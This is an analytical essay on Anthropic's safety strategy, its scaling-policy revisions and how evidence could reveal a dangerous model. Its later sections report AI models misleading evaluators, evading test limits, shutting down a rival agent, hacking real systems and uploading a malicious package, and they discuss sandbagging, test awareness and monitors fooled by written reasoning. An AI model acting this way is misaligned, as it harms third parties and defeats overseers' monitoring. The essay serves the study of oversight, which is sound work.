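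A lab could be in the same position. Suppose that its entry starts a race, which lowers the probability of the intermediate scenario from 33.3% to 13.3% and raises that of the pessimistic one from 33.3% to 53.3%. Total risk with the lab is then 0.333 × 1% + 0.133 × 30% + 0.533 × 56%, or 34.2%. Without the lab it is still 33.7%. Building is at least as good as not building in every row, but it makes a catastrophe more likely overall. This happens whenever the lab's entry shifts more than about 18 points of probability from the intermediate scenario to the pessimistic one.

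Racing can reduce the time researchers have to solve alignment, though it can't change the nature of the problem. The outcome of Anthropic's intermediate scenario depends on people's efforts, and therefore on how much time they have. A problem that researchers could solve in fifteen years may be hopeless if they have only three. So if the rows describe what is achievable in time, rather than only the nature of the problem, a race can move the world from one row to another.

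An analyst who prefers fixed rows has to put the same harm into the cells. Moving 20 of the intermediate scenario's 33.3 points means that in 60% of those cases, people face the pessimistic risk of 56% instead of 30%. The average risk in the intermediate row is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 56%, or 45.6%. That is worse than the 40% without the lab, so building no longer dominates. The total is still 34.2%. Either layout gives the right answer if the analyst uses it consistently. The analyst makes an error by defining the rows by what people can achieve in time and then assuming that the lab's decision doesn't affect the rows' probabilities.

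The shift could also favour the lab. If its work gave people more time and moved 20 percentage points of probability from the pessimistic scenario to the intermediate one, total risk would fall to 23.8%. A lab claiming this effect would risk counting it twice, because the 10-point improvement in the intermediate row may already include the same research.

How much one lab affects the pace is hard to establish. In the 2023 comments, one person guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because somebody there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another person answered that OpenAI may well have felt pressure from Anthropic, but that Anthropic had held Claude back and that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision. If Claude's existence made ChatGPT arrive sooner, the earlier arrival belongs in the table's column for building, even though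 it is fair to assign credit and blame according to who made each decision.

### Suspicious convergence

Someone who concludes that the same action is best in an easy world, a hard world and a hopeless one may have chosen the action first and found the reasons later. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, illustrates this pattern with Oliver, an imaginary opera enthusiast who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

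Lewis accepts that an option that is best by one standard will often be good by another, but argues that it will seldom be the best. Fast servers tend to be good tennis players, for example, but the fastest server is rarely the best player. This is partly chance, since other qualities also matter, and partly a trade-off, since a player who trains only to serve fast gives up some overall skill.

Lewis's point about different aims also applies to different scenarios, because in both cases one option has to come top of several rankings. If the three scenarios ranked the options independently, the chance that one option came top in all three would be 1 in 4 with two options and 1 in 25 with five. Real rankings are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they may help explain why "build" looks so strong when "do nothing" is its only competitor, and why it would be more surprising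 for it to win in every scenario against research behind the frontier, a campaign for a halt, and slower kinds of frontier development. If the critic is right that speed helps in the optimistic scenario and hurts in the pessimistic one, the rankings partly oppose each other, and it would be even more surprising for one option to come top in all three.

Lewis also describes signs of motivated reasoning. One is that a person learns something important but keeps the same plan and finds new arguments for it. Anthropic's history fits this to some extent. In the 2023 comments, a reader reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front without leading, so as not to speed up the race. aysja had a similar understanding of the original strategy and said that nobody had explained which safety concerns, if any, had led Anthropic to push the frontier. The evidence for the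 earlier policy is mostly private conversations, as aysja concedes. Companies do have good reasons to revise their plans, but if Anthropic was staying slightly behind for safety, it needed a safety argument for stopping.

Another sign is that people stop searching too early. Lewis describes people who support charities that fight poverty, become convinced that the far future matters most, and then argue that their usual charities happen to help the far future as well. They seldom check which charities would help it most. The same test applies to a lab. A company designed for the optimistic scenario would release useful products quickly, while one designed for the pessimistic scenario would put much more into gathering evidence of danger and ensuring that governments could act on it. It would be odd if the same product business were the best design for both. aysja thought that Anthropic behaved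 like the other labs "except with a slight bent towards safety", which, if true, is roughly what one would expect of a company designed for the more optimistic scenarios.

None of this proves that the lab is wrong. Lewis points out that Oliver could be both biased and right, and that dismissing an argument because of its source is a fallacy. But the source affects how much weight an argument deserves, particularly when outsiders can't check the numbers. Asking for the table is more useful than accusing the lab of bias, because such accusations tend to go in circles. The lab can reply that its critics have commitments of their own.

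Some options really are best in every row. This is most likely when an option works the same way whichever scenario is true. Suppose a lab can cheaply protect its trained models from theft. If alignment is easy, theft would mainly help people who want to misuse the models. If alignment is hard, thieves might remove the safeguards, and if alignment is impossible, theft would put dangerous systems in more hands. Protection helps in each case because fewer people have the models. It is hard to think of a scenario in which leaving them unprotected would be better, so the agreement across scenarios is no reason for suspicion.

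Building frontier models could be such an option too. In the first table, this requires an alarm chance of at least 2/3 and little or no effect on the scenario probabilities. If determined rivals raise the pessimistic baseline to 75%, an alarm chance of 1/6 is enough. A lab that believed this could honestly say that no result about the difficulty of alignment would change its mind. Other evidence could still change its mind, because the entries in the table are claims about the world. If governments ignored a serious warning, the lab would have to lower q. If a rival slowed down when the lab did, the lab would have to lower the baseline from 75% back towards 60%.

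## Anthropic's pause commitment and its replacement in 2026

In September 2023, six months after its essay on the three scenarios, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy is the closest thing to a stop condition that the company has published, because it set out in advance when Anthropic would stop training more capable models. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic stated its willingness in the 2023 policy, but in February 2026 it withdrew the main promise and kept some narrower ones.

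### The 2023 rule and its exceptions

Under the original rule, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, required filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (2023 wording, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

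A lab could follow this rule without knowing how hard alignment is. If the problem was hard but solvable, the pause would last until researchers had finished the safeguards. If it was unsolvable, a company that applied the rule honestly would never resume. The rule's weakness was that Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 fairly precisely but left the levels for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

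The rule also had an exception for reckless rivals. Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

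Anthropic revised other parts of the rule as its models improved. In 2024 it decided that reaching an early threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own would lead to more testing and no longer require ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, which has little to do with employees stealing weights. That may well be right, but a rule is a weak stop condition if the company keeps adjusting it as its models get close to triggering it. Mowshowitz complains that some requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

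The rule never forced a pause, because Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

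By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In a policy update on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with misalignment risks. Two weeks after the update, Anthropic published a new policy without that threshold.

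### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two can differ widely. If a model could help expert teams develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security that could withstand state-backed thieves. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz points out that anything short of the recommendations is insufficient by Anthropic's own account, because the company presents them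 as what it would take to keep everyone safe.

Two kinds of document replace the pause commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals, and a risk report every three to six months assesses the danger from Anthropic's models. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. A report that relies heavily on this reasoning needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

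An appendix sets out the two situations in which Anthropic still commits to delay. Both concern only "highly capable" models.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
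- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay for this.

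Version 3.0 set a high bar for a "highly capable" model, which had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress runs at double the pace it would have had without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means getting two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times as much computation and algorithms three times as good, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

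The July revision also specified that Anthropic will not consider the second condition met if AI tools greatly speed up research but only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives less cause to expect a runaway acceleration. The condition can therefore remain unmet even when AI does much of the work of building AI.

The two commitments to delay are the same in version 3.4 as in 3.0. In April, Anthropic added that they do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. The company called this addition a clarification, and the addition includes no new finding that would require Anthropic to stop. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*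 (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Most parts of the policy can take effect without delaying training.

### Rivals as a second dimension

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

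The 2023 scenarios differed in how hard AI is to make safe. Now, whether Anthropic has to stop depends on both that difficulty and what its rivals are doing. The table shows what the policy requires for a highly capable model.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | It can argue strongly that its model is safe | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Continue | Delay while the lead lasts |
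| All who are close can show that theirs are safe | Continue once its protections match theirs | Delay until its protections match theirs |
| At least one who is close cannot show this | Continue | No delay required |
| Too little to say | Continue | No delay required |

Suppose that the pessimistic scenario is true and that everyone reads the evidence correctly. Nobody can then make a strong argument that a very advanced system is safe, so the second row never applies. Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead, and only until someone catches up. If a rival is close behind, Anthropic must publish reports, get board approval and lobby, but it doesn't have to stop. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that nobody should develop very advanced AI in this scenario. The 2026 policy allows Anthropic to do so when several companies are racing, which is also when another competitor does the most harm.

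The last row also matters, because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. The 2024 rule required Anthropic to apply the safeguards unless it could show that a model was well short of a threshold, so uncertainty favoured caution. The new rule requires a delay only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about other companies, so uncertainty about rivals favours continuing. Williams and Freund describe a similar reversal. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and might relax them if rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

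If two evenly matched labs adopted the same policy and neither could show that its models were safe, neither would have to stop, because each could cite the other's continued development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that these commitments are not a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and he doubts that the race is a coordination problem. He thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not join it on any terms. He may be right about those companies, but a company that would gladly stop if Anthropic did can infer from this policy that it would probably have to stop first.

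Whether a lone pause does more harm than good also depends on how others respond. In the pessimistic scenario from the previous section's worked example, the invented risks were 80% if a lab builds and its warning is ignored, and 50% if the warning works. If a warning from a company that keeps building has a 10% chance of working, the risk is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 80%, or 77%. If the company pauses instead, the risk might still be 50% if the warning works, but rise to 85% if everyone ignores it, because less careful developers take the lead. Pausing would then be the better choice if it raised the warning's chance of working from 10% to more than about 23%. If an ignored pause would raise the risk to 95%, that chance would have to exceed 40%.

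Karnofsky and his critics disagree about how likely a pause was to raise alarm. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and defends deployment anyway. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to end the race is most credible when it comes from whoever is leading. Neither side had much evidence, because no leading lab had tried a long pause.

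### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He had pushed for the change for about a year and does not see it as a sad necessity. He says the original aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a central aim.

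Karnofsky argues that the old rule made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects more candid reports when a bad finding does not automatically trigger a pause.

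This is a problem for any stop condition where the company that would lose by stopping also takes the measurement. One solution is to remove the loss, and another is to let someone else measure. aysja argued that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, this is evidence that its experiment in governing itself has failed. The 2026 policy takes only a small step towards outside measurement. It requires an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one. Karnofsky says that qualified reviewers without ties to Anthropic are hard to find, and that the company wants to gain experience before it commits to more. The new conditions still create some of the old pressure, because a finding that Anthropic has a highly capable model and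 a clear lead could delay it by months, which gives its staff a reason not to find the evidence clear.

Karnofsky's second argument is that the old rule would have triggered a pause too early to persuade anyone, and that outsiders would have seen it as crying wolf. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", which is hard to resolve partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. A lab that pauses as soon as it cannot rule out a danger may therefore wait a long time before it can prove the danger to anyone else.

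He also argues that the political support never came. The founders of these policies hoped that governments would turn voluntary safeguards into law. California, New York and the European Union did start to require companies to publish safety frameworks, but no government came close to requiring a pause. If there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power, Karnofsky says, the situation might be different. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, I.M.J. McInnis, replied that political will is partly up to the companies. McInnis wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, having disparaged the idea in earlier essays. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the point. If only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for regulation than it has. (Amodei did call for a coordinated slowdown later in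 the year.)

Finally, Karnofsky argues that a rule written years in advance may require the wrong thing. Many people took the old policy to imply that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its model weights from the most capable states. The research institute RAND says that level of security is currently impossible and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's leaders thought they might reach the AI capabilities that would trigger this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for the company to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The requirement also failed to motivate useful work, because staff could choose only between projects unlikely to succeed and small improvements. He compares this to a runner who would go faster by aiming for a personal best than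 for the world record.

He thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances and has a private document describing them, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. The document may help Anthropic decide when to pause, but only its staff can read it, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the company should have paused.

### Whether the old rule was a commitment

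Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. He thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but on the merits, not because it had "accidentally promised some dumb things". He objects that a company that can change its conditions for pausing whenever it likes has not committed to pausing when they are met. He argues that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, which the policy did not mention.

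Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz reprints an example from after the first version came out, in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had been preparing a deceptive version of Claude, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said this had been a claim about what the conditions were, not a guarantee that Anthropic would never change them. He now thinks people should place less hope in such policies, because they depended on governments turning them into law.

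The wording supports Hubinger's distinction, since every version of the policy said that Anthropic could revise it. But the critic wanted to know what would make Anthropic stop, and a threshold that the company can change when it gets there does not answer that question.

People also relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He added that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, partly agreed, saying that the company and many employees, Thomas included, had shown poor judgement by making the policy sound far more ironclad than it was. Thomas thought the policy had played some role in recruitment but disputed the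 point about regulation, because showing that if-then rules worked was supposed to make such laws more likely. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific accounts he had seen of who promised what to whom.

A company can rewrite any rule it writes for itself, so how well the rule holds depends on how difficult and unpopular rewriting it would be. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, since this revision took about a year of hard work. The other main deterrent was public anger, which Mowshowitz describes as the mechanism that was supposed to enforce the promise. Anthropic accepted both the work and the anger before any threshold had forced it to pause. By Karnofsky's own estimate, the alternative might have been a pause lasting years. As long as breaking a promise is so much less of a burden than keeping it, the promise is unlikely to stop a company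 that has come to think stopping is a mistake. Medical trials involve a similar difficulty, and an independent committee often recommends when to stop them.

### Candour about a weaker rule

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They see three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have meant losing the lead and its safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for reckless rivals, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

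Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

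The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that finds ways past the company's filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2027 and the completion date as 6 October 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that setting achievable goals gets work done. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, and missing the goal would not have stopped any training.

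A gradual approach also lacks the clear warning that a fixed threshold can provide. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment prompts anyone to act. An if-then rule forces a decision when its threshold is crossed, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, while a series of reports that each show slightly more risk than the last may never force one.

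Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to, but holds that the company broke important promises and made future agreements harder, among labs and between labs and governments. He advises people to read the new policy as a plan of action and to judge it by how far they trust Anthropic's leaders. He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and suspended general releases of new advanced models. Amodei called the delays costly, but described the six-week postponement as a proactive step and not a response to a safety or security risk. Anthropic was therefore willing to slow down at some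 expense, but it did so by choice and not because its policy required it.

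## Whether a lab can tell which scenario it is in

Anthropic's current policy seldom requires it to stop, so whether it pauses will mostly depend on its leaders' judgement. In the pessimistic scenario, they would first have to recognise that they were in it. The alarm chance depends first on this recognition, because without it they would have no warning to give. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and said people should assume they might be in a bad one until the evidence shows otherwise. Evidence can show this only if it would look different in good and bad scenarios.

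### What a passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an observation in one scenario divided by its probability in another. A lab can update on an observation by multiplying each scenario's prior probability by the probability of the observation in that scenario, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely, and a new model passes every behavioural test (a test that looks only at what the model does). The probability of passing them all is 0.95 in the optimistic scenario, because ordinary training works; 0.5 in the intermediate scenario, because training leaves flaws that often show; and 0.9 in the pessimistic scenario, because the model is capable enough to recognise the tests and behave well in them. All these numbers are invented.

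| Scenario | Start | Chance of passing behavioural tests | After a pass | Chance of passing a second test | After passing both | After failing only the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33% | 0.95 | 40% | 0.9 | 62% | 10% |
| Intermediate | 33% | 0.5 | 21% | 0.5 | 18% | 26% |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 0.9 | 38% | 0.3 | 20% | 65% |

The perfect score raises the probability of the pessimistic scenario from 33% to 38%. It mostly lowers the probability of the intermediate scenario, and it hardly separates the optimistic scenario from the pessimistic one, since the likelihood ratio between them is only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. Failing the behavioural tests would raise the intermediate scenario to 77% and leave the optimistic scenario at 8% and the pessimistic one at 15%, because visible misbehaviour is typical of a problem that is hard but workable. On these numbers, neither result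 can raise the probability of the pessimistic scenario above 38%.

The second test would be harder for a dangerous model to pass. It could, for example, check whether the model's internal computations match its good behaviour. If the model passes both tests, the probability of the pessimistic scenario falls to 20%, but if it fails the second, the probability rises to 65%. In the earlier worked example with an alarm chance of 0.5, the lab should stop once the pessimistic scenario is more than twice as likely as the intermediate one. That ratio is 1.8 after the behavioural tests, 1.1 if the model passes both tests, and 2.5 if it fails the second, so the lab should stop only in the last case.

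All of this depends on the 0.3 probability that a dangerous model passes the second test. If it were 0.8, the pessimistic scenario would still have a 39% probability after a pass on both tests, and the second test would have given the lab almost no evidence about that scenario.

Nobody can measure that figure directly, because nobody has a model known to come from the pessimistic scenario. Researchers instead use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately made misaligned. In 2023, for example, Evan Hubinger was preparing a version of Claude with a hidden goal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him on the value of model organisms as "a testing ground for iteration". If researchers plant a flaw in twenty models and a test finds it in fifteen, the test's detection rate for that flaw is 75%. That rate may not hold for an unplanted flaw in a more capable model.

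There is some reason to take the 0.9 seriously too. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a fall in detected cheating could mean either that the training worked or that the detection stopped working.

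### Interpretability as the second test

In *Core Views*, Anthropic named mechanistic interpretability as the way to tell the best case from the worst, though it expected this to be very difficult even with interpretability. The approach is attractive because a model might learn to give the right answers in every test, but disguising the computations that produce them would be much harder.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes what happened next. Researchers had already found that single neurons do not correspond to single concepts. In 2023 they had a breakthrough with combinations of neurons, called features, and mapped many of them in an artificially simple 512-neuron model. One feature seemed to represent God. But by 2024 and 2025, the methods were doing poorly on real language models,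 and different teams mapping the same model were getting different results. The "God" feature might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Simpler methods generally did as well as the maps at practical jobs such as detecting lies. Researchers then gave up on finding a single technique that would explain a whole model and turned to a variety of more limited ones.

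*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made this change. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with tasks that researchers can test on today's models. One of the case studies behind the change was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition and found that the model then behaved somewhat worse. They could run this second test without understanding the whole model.

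The turn to more practical methods weakens the 2023 argument, though it may well be sensible, especially if there is little time. A complete account of a model could have given a lab strong evidence that the model was safe. A partial tool is better at finding problems than at ruling them out, because when it finds nothing, the problem may be in a part of the model that the tool doesn't reach. In the table's terms, a complete account is like a second test that a dangerous model passes 30% of the time, and a partial tool is like one that it passes far more often. If Anthropic is in the pessimistic scenario, it is now less likely to find out by the method it originally had in mind.

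### The risk reports and METR's reviews

For now, Anthropic has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence, as it does in its risk reports. The report of 14 August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of how the models behaved in evaluations. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of test environments, and shut down a rival agent in an experiment where several agents competed for resources. All this happened under controlled and deliberately extreme conditions.

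The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a chain of claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. One of the most important is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious flaw that affects a model's behaviour widely and that nobody has found, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it in four ways:

- Experience with its earlier models makes such a flaw unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce bad models makes it somewhat unlikely.
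- The particular training these models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment of the models themselves makes it unlikely.

Four moderate pieces of evidence can together be strong evidence if they are independent. If each is three times as probable when a model has no hidden flaw as when it has one, together they multiply the odds that the model is sound by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). But the first and the last both depend heavily on tests of behaviour, and a flaw that let a model pass one set of tests might well let its predecessors pass theirs. If those two count as one piece of evidence, the odds rise by a factor of only 27. This matters because the next safeguard is weaker. Anthropic claims only that measures such as monitoring are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has an unknown pervasive flaw.

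Anthropic lists the main ways the argument could fail. Models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. They may also recognise tests more often than it thinks. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, explains that a model could then "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company is working on more realistic tests, but it admits that its measures of models' test awareness are also imperfect.

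METR, the non-profit evaluator, has reviewed parts of these reports three times. METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating AI research was "very low".

The second review, in October, concerned misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring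 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing is more informative than the agreement itself. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one in any of the three scenarios, so the absence of catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and does not help distinguish them. An assessment that relied on alignment training having worked would have been evidence for the easier scenarios. The actual assessment describes the situation in July and will become less reassuring as the models improve.

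They may be improving quickly. The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had much better access this time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

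On both subjects, an outside reviewer accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the present but doubted its ability to notice a change. The doubt matters more than the agreement, because the pessimistic branch of Anthropic's strategy depends on noticing such a change.

### Models that entered real systems

Less planned evidence also emerged in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told to find secret information on a fictional network and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the internet open. Anthropic found the three cases by searching 141,006 test runs.

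That search missed a fourth case, which staff came across while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The result is fairly reassuring about how common such events are. But the fourth case went unnoticed from January until August, and staff found it partly because an outside group was going to look at the records.

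Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz reports that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from this claim. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic classed them as misalignment of two kinds. One was biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was recklessness in pursuing a task.

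In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. To test whether its stated belief that it was in a simulation explained this behaviour, researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to judge them real. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

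Anthropic concedes that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. This matters for identifying a scenario because a model's written reasoning is one of the main things safety researchers read. One of Anthropic's monitors also relied too heavily on written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% once researchers removed the reasoning. Other safeguards did better, and the filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three cases Anthropic studied in depth. Interpretability, the intended second test, gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

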